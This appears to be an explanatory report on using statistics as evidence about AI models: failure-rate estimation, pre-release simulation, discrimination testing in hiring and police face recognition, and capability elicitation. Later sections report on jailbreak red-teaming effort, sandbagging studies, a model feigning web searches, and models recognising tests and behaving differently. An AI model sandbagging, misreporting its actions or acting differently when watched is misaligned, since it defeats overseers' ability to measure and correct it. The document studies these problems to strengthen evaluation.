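Sampling 10,000 replies to every question is expensive, so Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, and push the copy's activity towards the harmful pattern. They then sample *k* replies from the copy and estimate the original model's failure rate as

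(1/*k*) × the sum, over the harmful replies, of *P*(reply in the original) / *P*(reply in the copy)

For example, suppose the original gives a certain harmful reply once in 100,000 tries and the copy gives it once in ten. Each time the reply appears in the copy's samples, it counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. In 1,000 samples it should appear about 100 times, which adds up to 0.01 failures, or the original's rate of one in 100,000. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

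The estimate is right on average, but a single run can badly understate the risk. Suppose the original also gives a second harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, and the copy gives it only once in 100,000. In 99% of runs with 1,000 samples from the copy, the second reply would not appear. The developer would then report a rate of about one in 100,000 when the true rate was 11 times that. Angell and colleagues reduce this danger by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the copy, but they cannot be sure the copy fails in all the ways the original does.

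*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) objects that such methods need examples of the failure to begin with, and finding these can be as hard as the original problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without an unsafe copy. It uses the model's internal activity to identify unfinished replies that look likely to end in failure, and repeatedly shifts effort towards them.

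An outside expert in a lawsuit may have no access to a model's internals. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It tests a batch of prompts, keeps the 10% that produced the most extreme behaviour, generates variations on those and repeats. If 30% of the last batch crosses the chosen threshold after two such steps, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With this method, the researchers estimated that GPT-5.4 produces replies of at least 20,000 tokens 1.3% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 does so 0.03% of the time, at the reasoning settings they tested.

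Those rates do not apply to ordinary users, because a smaller model's vocabulary determines which prompts the method builds. Among the open models, using a different small model changed some estimates about a hundredfold. The method also needs behaviour that comes in degrees, such as the length of a reply. A chatbot either disclosed an account number or did not, so testers would have to invent a scale for how close it came.

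### Certain lower bounds and uncertain forecasts

Even the rule of three carries a 5% risk of error. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) calculates a limit with no such risk, but a lower limit on the failure rate rather than an upper one. Anyone who can read a model's next-token probabilities can multiply them to get the exact probability of a complete reply. The method searches for harmful replies to one fixed prompt and adds up their probabilities. The true failure rate for that prompt must be at least this total, because any harmful replies the search missed can only increase the rate.

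In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for dangerous information, and a reply counted as harmful if it contained any of a few listed words. Ordinary sampling found no harmful replies and put their rate between zero and 5%. With the same amount of computation, the new method proved that the rate was at least four in ten million.

This helps a claimant more than a developer, because it can disprove but not support a claim that the model never gives such a reply. A developer could in principle get a guaranteed upper limit by adding up the probabilities of harmless replies and subtracting the total from 100%. But a model spreads its probability over so many long replies that the total would usually stay far below 100%.

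Developers also want to know about failures too rare to appear in a test of practical size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025) estimate the risk of such failures by extrapolation. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful reply, even if its reply in the test was safe. They then use the ten riskiest queries to estimate how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases.

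They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in queries. For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one in 100 million chance of a harmful reply (10^−8), and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (10^−4). The exponent has halved, and if it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will have a 1% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 a 10% chance. Testers can therefore use a small test with no failures to predict serious trouble at a larger scale.

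Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested this on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. Across all test sizes, forecasts for the riskiest query were too low 34% of the time. In most experiments they measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because counting every harmful reply would have taken too much computation.

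Such forecasts are useful for planning, but a court should treat them with caution. If the forecast is one failure in a million, the true rate could easily be one in 100,000, and about one forecast in seven was off by more than that factor of ten. Nobody has checked whether the pattern holds over the much larger step from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones. The forecasts also depend on future queries being the same kind as the test queries.

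### Simulating a release

Testers can make their prompts more realistic by taking them from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations to check the predictions. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models.

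Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the frequency would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got seven right. The simulated conversations also looked much more like real use to a model asked to spot tests, which reduces the risk that the new model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

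Its predictions of exact rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final predictions before looking at the results, although they had improved the method after the model's release. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model gave slightly better predictions overall. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which OpenAI may be able to fix. A developer that had given a regulator the predicted rate would still have greatly understated how often the model did this.

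Williams and colleagues also searched about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and allowed for up to ten different new behaviours. This gave a limit of about 0.003%, whereas the rule of three would have given about 0.0004%. A behaviour with a rate of 0.003% should appear about 20 times in the sample and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The limit depends on the assumption about the audit, which has little evidence behind it. The audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but that was one fairly common behaviour.

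Simulations are still unlikely to catch rarer failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. The data also left out business customers, programmers' direct access to the models, and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not apply to those uses.

Outsiders can make similar but less accurate predictions with public data. When the researchers replaced OpenAI's private data with WildChat, a public collection of older chatbot conversations, the average prediction was off by a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75. A claimant's expert with access to the model could use such a collection to check the developer's figures.

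### Which burdens a failure rate can meet

A test run without a failure will usually satisfy a burden of production. It can satisfy a burden of persuasion when the law allows some failures and the dispute is about how many. Suppose a court holds that the public may expect a companion chatbot to encourage self-harm in no more than one in 100,000 conversations with distressed teenagers. About 300,000 test conversations without a failure would support the claim that the chatbot meets this standard at 95% confidence, provided the conversations were independent, realistic and accurately graded.

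A civil court may need less evidence. A judge who started by assuming that every failure rate was equally likely would find the claim more probable than not after about 70,000 clean conversations. A judge who already had reasons to suspect the chatbot would need more conversations.

A regulator may want much stronger evidence if a mistake would do serious harm. Kaur considers a regulator that starts with even odds on whether a model fails once in 1,000 times or once in 2,000, and regards a wrongful release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay. It would need 9,204 clean tests before approving the model. If both failure rates were ten times lower, it would need about 92,000. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to show, from that record alone, that the chance of one is less than one in ten million each year, as in the safety case Buhl and colleagues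 sketched.

As in the example of the bank's chatbot, a low failure rate is weak evidence about a particular incident or about what a model can do. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B seemed to refuse nearly every question on the first try but could answer most of them.

A failure rate measured on randomly chosen prompts is weak evidence of how a model will behave when people choose prompts to make it fail. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt fails once in 1,000 tries, or that one prompt in 1,000 fails every time. Ordinary users would see the same number of failures in both cases. In the second case, an attacker who found one of the bad prompts could use it as often as they liked and post it online for others.

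Attackers can also reword a request or repeat it. Angell and colleagues had another model produce 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each question. Phi-4 had about a five in a trillion chance of giving a harmful reply to one question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. For the riskiest rewording, which asked for ways to "belittle" someone, the chance was 1.5 in 1,000. If a question has a one in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, someone who asks it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

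A developer can try to include attackers in the estimate. *SCARCE* (2026) proposes a method for calculating the failure rate when a given share of users are hostile. Suppose attackers send one request in 1,000 and succeed a fifth of the time. They would cause 200,000 failures in every billion requests, even if the model never failed with anyone else. The estimate depends on the attackers' numbers and skill, which may change when someone publishes a new technique.

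The bound is unreliable if the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and a larger sample does not fix this. A model that misbehaves only when it detects no test can pass every recognisable test, whether there are 3,000 or ten million.

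## Comparing how a model treats different groups

A low overall failure rate can hide discrimination, because a model that wrongly rejects 1% of applicants may make nearly all of those mistakes with one group. To answer a discrimination claim, a developer has to compare groups. It can compare the outcomes of real applicants, or change only a name or another sign of group membership in an application and see whether the decision changes. Chance will usually produce some difference, so the developer has to show that the difference is too small to matter.

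### Selection rates and error rates

The simplest comparison is between selection rates, the share of each group that the model picks. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted in 1978, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. A model that shortlists 20% of men and 15% of women fails, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's.

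The rule ignores sample size. A firm that shortlists four of 20 men and three of 20 women fails, although shortlisting one more woman would have made the rates equal. With a million applicants of each sex, a firm could shortlist 50% of the men and 41% of the women and still pass, although chance could not explain a difference of 90,000 people.

Selection rates also ignore qualifications. Auditors can account for them by comparing error rates, such as how often the model rejects men and women who could have done the job. But an employer rarely learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Auditors can instead adjust for relevant qualifications. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes an audit of rankings that checks whether a candidate's position depends on group membership, and whether that dependence remains after the adjustment. Adjusting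 can hide discrimination if the qualifications themselves reflect it, as past promotions would at a firm that seldom promoted women.

### Equivalence testing

A standard significance test measures how surprising the data would be if there were no difference between the groups. A finding of "no significant difference" may only mean that the test was too small to detect a difference, as in the trial of bleeding treatments that Altman and Bland criticised.

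Take a model that shortlists 20% of 400 men and 18% of 400 women. The gap is 2 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.20 × 0.80/400 + 0.18 × 0.82/400) ≈ 2.8 points

The 90% confidence interval is the gap plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about −2.6 to 6.6 points. It includes zero, so the gap is not statistically significant, but it also includes a gap of 5 points in favour of men. A test of this size would miss a true difference between rates of 20% and 15% more than half the time.

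Equivalence testing reverses the starting assumption. Before the test, the developer sets an equivalence margin, the largest gap it will treat as no difference. It then assumes that the true gap is at least that large and tests whether the data rule this out in both directions. In practice, the developer checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies inside the margin. If the true gap is at or beyond the margin, the developer will wrongly find equivalence at most about 5% of the time.

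| People per group | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −2.6 to 6.6 points | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 0.6 to 3.4 points | Yes | Yes |

The larger test finds a real gap and shows that it is smaller than 5 points. A company that reported only statistical significance would look better with the smaller test, even though that test proves much less.

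The result depends heavily on the margin. A margin of 5 points is generous here, because it would allow rates of 20% and 15%, which fail the four-fifths rule. A narrower margin requires far more data. If both true rates are 20%, a developer needs about 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, but about 27,000 per group to show it within 1 point. Discrimination statutes generally set no margin, so the developer would have to persuade the court that its choice was reasonable.

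### Police face-recognition tests

A difference that is not statistically significant can easily be reported as equal treatment, as the National Physical Laboratory's tests of UK police systems show. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) reports the test that South Wales Police obtained after *Bridges*. About 400 actors and police cadets made some 4,000 passes in front of police cameras in London and Cardiff. The laboratory compared the footage with a watchlist of 178,000 other people's faces. At the default match threshold of 0.60, the software wrongly matched four Asian people, three Black people and no white people, although white people made 45% of the passes. Mansfield still called the system equitable at this setting because the imbalance was not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.56, the software wrongly matched 22 Black,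 eight Asian and three white people.

London's Metropolitan Police kept using the system and pointed to the lack of significant bias at 0.60. The criminologist Pete Fussey objected that the sample was too small to support this claim, according to Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts*. The figures support his objection, because seven falsely matched people are far too few to establish that the rates are equal. If false matches fell on people in proportion to their passes, the chance that all seven would be Asian or Black is 0.55^7, or about 1.5%. That calculation overstates the evidence of bias, because the comparison was chosen after seeing the result.

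The police would have a better case if they made a claim about absolute rates, such as that the gap between groups' false match rates is below one in 1,000. A small number of false matches would help them show this. For a realistic watchlist of 10,000 faces, Mansfield estimated that the software would wrongly match Black men about once in 4,300 searches, the highest rate of any group, and white people less than once in 10,000. Even with a gap that small, Black people might still be several times as likely as white people to be stopped by mistake.

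The laboratory later ran the same footage through another company's software for *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At a threshold of 55, only three people set off the seven false alerts, and the percentages imply that one Black woman set off five of them. The laboratory called the system equitable at this setting because the differences were not significant. Where a difference was significant, the laboratory checked whether the worst-affected group's rate exceeded one in 1,000, which works somewhat like an equivalence margin. The system failed this test at a threshold of 50 with a watchlist of 18,000.

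The same check would have been inconclusive at a threshold of 55. The estimated rate for Black women, scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, was about 0.083%. The standard error was just as large, so the true rate could easily exceed 0.1%.

Cambridge researchers tested the same technology for Essex Police with 188 actors. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If race made no difference, at least four of six would be Black only about 4% of the time. The system was also significantly more likely to recognise Black people who were on the watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory had seen a similar pattern among men that was not statistically significant, so the two findings are compatible. Essex Police suspended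 the cameras, then revised its procedures and said it was confident it could resume.

The clearest bias appeared in older software that police use to search a national database of custody photographs. National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports that, at a threshold of 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match for 0.04% of white, 4.0% of Asian and 5.5% of Black subjects. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) said that a replacement could run at settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) described a new algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Finding no significant variation cannot prove that an algorithm is without bias, because a small test can miss real differences. The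 government also plans to require independent bias testing by law, so it will matter whether a system can pass merely because the test was small.

### Changing only the name

A paired test gives a model two applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership, usually the name. Researchers first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) applied it to 14 language models, asking each whether to call back the candidates in 24,024 pairs, with one typically Black and one typically white name per pair. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap.

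GPT-5.4-mini came close to equality, with a gap of 0.14 points in favour of Black names. The 95% interval ran from 0.48 points in their favour to 0.21 points in favour of white names. Since the whole interval lies within 1 point of zero, the result would pass an equivalence test with a 1-point margin. The estimate is this precise because the researchers paired the applications, which removed the differences between candidates. Without pairing, they would have needed more than four times as many applications to match that precision.

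GPT-5.4-mini still gave the two candidates different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%. It favoured the white name in 871 and the Black name in 904, so the differences nearly cancelled out in the average. Some of them may come from rounding in the computers that run the model, but the names probably explain many. The result is good evidence against a general racial gap in this test, but it would not disprove an individual's claim that the model rejected them because of their name.

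A model can also pass a simple paired test and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first told the models not to discriminate and ran the kind of test earlier researchers had used. Racial gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. They then added an employer's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, and in some tests told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps rose to as much as 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. The racial gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points.

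A developer would struggle to predict how the details interacted. With one company's description, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gap disappeared when the models had to reason step by step, then returned when they were told to be selective. Karvonen and Marks also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed. The model's stated reasoning never mentioned either.

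Gao and colleagues found smaller gaps in the same direction in most newer models. They named the employer in each advert but did not describe its culture or ask the model to be selective, so they did not repeat the conditions that produced the largest gaps. Other wording can reverse the direction of the gap. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower scores when the advert used "agentic" language, which stresses traits such as ambition and independence. Much of the effect came from labels that stated each candidate's group, so it may be weaker when a model sees only a name.

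A vendor whose customers write their own adverts and instructions would therefore have to test a wide range of them, or limit its claim to the ones it tested. Even a thorough paired test mainly addresses direct discrimination. It holds the address, schools and work history constant, so it cannot detect a disadvantage that arises because those details differ between groups. The developer needs to compare real outcomes between groups to detect that kind of disadvantage.

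### Conflicting measures, small groups and missing data

A model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants in each of two groups, where 500 people in group A and 300 in group B would repay a loan. If its model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not in both groups, its error rates are equal, but it approves 50% of group A and only 38% of group B.

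| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 400 | 240 |
| Approved, would not repay | 100 | 140 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 38% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 80% | 63% |

The error rates are identical, but the approval rates fail the four-fifths rule and an approval predicts repayment less reliably in group B. When repayment rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot equalise all of these measures. The police database software had a similar conflict. At a threshold of 0.9, it produced no false matches for anyone, but it found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and only 87% of the Black people. In experiments for *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020), the choice of measure and the decision threshold both affected whether a test detected bias. A claim that a model is "fair" therefore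 means little unless it specifies the measure and the threshold.

Results for a broad group can hide differences within it. At the 0.8 threshold, the database software's false-match rate was 5.5% for Black people overall, but 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. The test included only 60 Black women, so even if the software had falsely matched none of them, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of Black women affected would have been about 5%. Small or unequal groups also weaken comparisons of overall accuracy. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) confirmed this in simulations for one common measure.

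Checking many subgroups makes false positives more likely. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and none of the groups really differ, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. It can use a stricter threshold for each comparison, but then it will miss more real gaps.

Developers often do not know who belongs to which group. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask credit applicants about race except for mortgages, so analysts estimate it from surnames and addresses. Random errors in these estimates make gaps look smaller. Suppose a lender approves 20% of one group and 12% of another of equal size, and the analyst puts a fifth of each group in the wrong one. The measured rates are then 18.4% and 13.6%. The true gap of 8 points appears as 4.8, so with enough applicants the lender would pass a test that allows gaps of up to 5 points.

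### Selective reporting and gamed audits

The company usually chooses the measure, the groups, the threshold and the period, so it can try several combinations and report only the one that looks best. If the true gap equals the equivalence margin, a single test wrongly shows equivalence about 5% of the time. In that case, a company that runs ten independent tests has about a 40% chance of getting at least one false finding of equivalence that it can publish.

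The company can also choose which data the auditor sees. Suppose a model shortlists 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. If the company leaves 250 rejected women out of the file it gives the auditor, the women's rate becomes 150 out of 750, or 20%, the same as the men's, even though every record in the file is genuine. The company could also have the auditor test a different version of the model from the one its customers use.

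Organisations can mislead people about bias without falsifying anything. The Home Office's summary said the database software was more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances", but omitted the figures, which were in the full report. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said it was disappointing that nobody had told it about the bias earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the bias had been known for over a year, and police forces had successfully argued against a measure to reduce it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects.

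An audit is more convincing if the company chooses the measure, groups, margin and sample size in advance and reports every test it runs. The auditor should draw the sample from the complete records and confirm which version of the model it is testing. Requiring proof of equivalence removes the incentive to run a small test, because a small sample makes equivalence harder to show.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

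If a model disadvantages a group, the company may argue that no less discriminatory alternative exists. In general, that claim is probably false. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the data, so repeated training produces models that have similar accuracy but make different decisions about individuals. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer et al., 2024) explains that some of these models will have more disparate impact than others. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black et al., 2024) argues that a company can "almost certainly" find a less discriminatory model with some effort, although finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

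A company's statement that it searched and found nothing better is therefore weak evidence unless it describes the search. The company may have trained three models or 3,000. If it trains 99 models by the same random procedure, the next has a 1% chance of having a smaller gap than all of them, because each of the 100 is equally likely to have the smallest. By the same reasoning, if it trains another 99, there is a 50% chance that at least one will have a smaller gap than any of the first 99. The improvement may be tiny, so a court would also want to know how much the company could expect to reduce the gap by training more models.

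*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to calculate when a company can stop training new models to reduce the gap between groups. The company states the cost of training another model and how much it values a reduction in the gap. For example, if each model costs £1,000 and the company values a 1-point reduction at £100,000, it should continue while it expects another model to reduce the gap by more than 0.01 points. The paper's algorithm uses the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit on that expected reduction, which holds with high probability. Once the limit falls below 0.01 points, the company can stop and show the calculation to a court. In tests on credit and housing data, the reduction from each new model fell to hundredths of a percentage point after about 60 models, and in several cases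 much sooner.

This supports only the limited claim that retraining in the same way is unlikely to help much. Using different data, other information about applicants or another training method might reduce the gap further. A company could also stop searching early by putting a low value on reducing discrimination, so a court would have to examine that figure too.

Stronger claims are possible for simple models. Hays and colleagues cite work by Gillis and colleagues indicating that a developer may be able to find the least discriminatory model of some simple types. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024) proposes a statistical test of whether an algorithm has a less discriminatory alternative, given the information the algorithm can use. If the test found no significant evidence of an alternative, the company would again have to show that it had enough data to detect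 one.

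## Deliberate attempts to bring the behaviour out

Ordinary prompts and group comparisons show how a model treats ordinary users, but they reveal little about what a determined person could get it to do. To find that out, testers have to try to bring the behaviour out with clever prompts, extra tools or further training, which researchers call elicitation. If a skilled team tries hard and fails, less skilled people will probably fail too. The team's failure is good evidence that the model lacks an ability, but much weaker evidence that it will not use an ability it has.

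### How an inability argument works

An inability argument is an argument that a model could not cause a particular harm even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set one out for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They begin with the easiest ways a model could add to the danger, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with anything harder. In one of these, the model lets a technical person with no security expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.

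Nobody can safely test a model's cyber risk on a real power station, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It runs the model on its own or with people helping, and compares the results with an apprentice's. The broad claim that the model adds no unacceptable cyber risk then rests on a narrower claim that others can check, namely that the model scored no higher than an apprentice on these tasks. The developer also lists defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine the argument unless the developer answers them. For example, the model may have failed only because the test software garbled its commands.

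The testers have to try at least as hard as the attackers they stand in for. A small team working for two weeks may represent a lone criminal, but not an intelligence agency. The testers also need the same access as the attackers. If the developer plans to let people download the model, attackers will be able to retrain it, so the testers should retrain it too.

The proxy tasks should be easier than the real harm. A model that cannot break into a practice computer with a known flaw is unlikely to break into a guarded one, but failure at a task harder than the real attack proves little. Testing the model alone can also understate what a person could do with its help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which non-experts planned a virology experiment. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those using AI models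 as for those using only the internet. At that ratio, a 20% success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 54% in the AI group.

A developer needs to leave a margin between its model's test score and the danger level, because better tools can raise the score later. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent two weeks improving the instructions and software around one leading model. The model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, although the model had not changed. If a developer set the danger level at 50% and its model scored 43%, it could declare the model safe, and outsiders could push the same model past 50% a few weeks later. The margin should be largest for a model that people can download, because the developer cannot recall it.

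### Red-teaming and the effort it takes

Many models have dangerous knowledge, so their developers claim that safeguards will stop people from getting at it. They check this claim by red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden requests.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two tests of filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, but nobody found one. In the second, a week-long public trial in February 2025 with eight questions, the filters held for five days before four participants got answers to all eight. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal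 and another borderline.

The second result is consistent with the first. If attackers find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate per hour of work, then by the rule of three, 3,000 hours without one do not rule out a rate of about one per 1,000 hours. At that rate, the 3,700 hours of the public trial would have produced three or four. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and attackers improve with practice. Participants in the public trial also got automated feedback on whether each answer counted, which made their task easier than a real attacker's.

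Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a later version. Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of red-teaming, but they did find one high-risk vulnerability.

| Test | Hours of work | Universal jailbreaks | Highest plausible discovery rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 3,000 | 0 | 1 per 1,000 hours |
| Public trial | 3,700 | 1 | 1 per 780 hours |
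| Later version | 1,700 | 0 | 1 per 570 hours |

Testers found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of work on the later version, but this is weaker evidence than it appears. If attackers could still find them at the public trial's rate of one per 3,700 hours, testers would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. One of the design changes cut successful attacks by more than half, which is better evidence of progress.

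Attackers can also put in far more hours than testers. At one discovery per 3,700 hours, 50,000 people trying for an hour each would find about 13. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested, but the effort varied widely. An expert needed ten minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

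A developer can therefore credibly claim that finding a bypass takes a stated amount of effort, but not that no bypass exists. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and calculated what an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every area tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found none and estimated that an attacker would need more than $14,000. It adds that this result is "not a certificate of safety", since it tried only some attacks and an expert could probably do better.

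These figures could matter in a product liability case, where a developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen how a user misused its model. A bypass that takes an expert seven hours supports that argument much better than one that anybody can copy from a website. But a bypass that was hard to find can quickly become easy to copy once someone publishes it. The Institute's attack took only ten minutes because the weakness was already public.

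### Models that hide an ability

A model's failure on a test is evidence of inability only if the model performed as well as it could. Sandbagging means performing below that level. To study it, researchers train a strong model to imitate a weaker one unless the prompt contains a password. They can then use the password to confirm that the model still has the ability, and ask other people to bring that ability out without the password.

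*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes such an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. One team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three honest, and gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the testers. The testing team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

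| Phase | Sandbagging models caught | Honest models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without training | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| With training | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first phase, the testers cleared one of the two sandbagging models, calling it "the only model that should be deployed". They caught it in the second phase but stopped suspecting the other sandbagger. In both phases they flagged a larger share of the honest models than of the sandbagging ones, so a clean result was not evidence that a model wasn't sandbagging. But five models are far too few to measure either rate. Catching one sandbagger out of two is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere between about 1% and 99%. In an easier practice round, the testers caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms.

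In the exercise, sandbagging proved easier to remove than to detect. When the researchers trained a sandbagging model on a single correct solution to the kind of task it was failing, the model recovered its full performance. The testers ran out of time to try this on one of the two sandbagging models, but it worked when tried afterwards. Some honest models also improved, one of them by 10 percentage points, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. A developer making an inability claim does not need to know which models were sandbagging, because the developer can train every model this way and rely on the resulting score.

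Training a model to reveal hidden abilities works less well when the tester has no correct solutions to train it on, which may happen with the most advanced tasks. Training on one kind of task also failed to expose a model that hid its ability only on another kind. Taylor and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may be easier to unlock than one that started sandbagging for its own reasons.

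It is uncertain whether models sandbag without being trained or told to. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model that reasoned openly about underperforming. This search would miss a model that left such reasoning out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the model, states that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing.

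### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of tests that put Claude Haiku 4.5 in extreme situations, such as an opportunity to blackmail somebody. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the company said it did not trust the results to represent real behaviour because the model had often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests.

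Models have come to recognise tests more often since then. Anthropic uses software that reads a model's internal activity to find cases where the model treats a situation as a test and this affects its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the software found this in 43% of test transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema criticises Anthropic for not estimating how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

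Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models differed between test prompts and prompts from real use. A simple detector could rank a random test prompt above a random real one at least 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the models contain information that helps distinguish tests from real use, but not that they act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

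A model's behaviour in a test may depend more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it knows it is being tested. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

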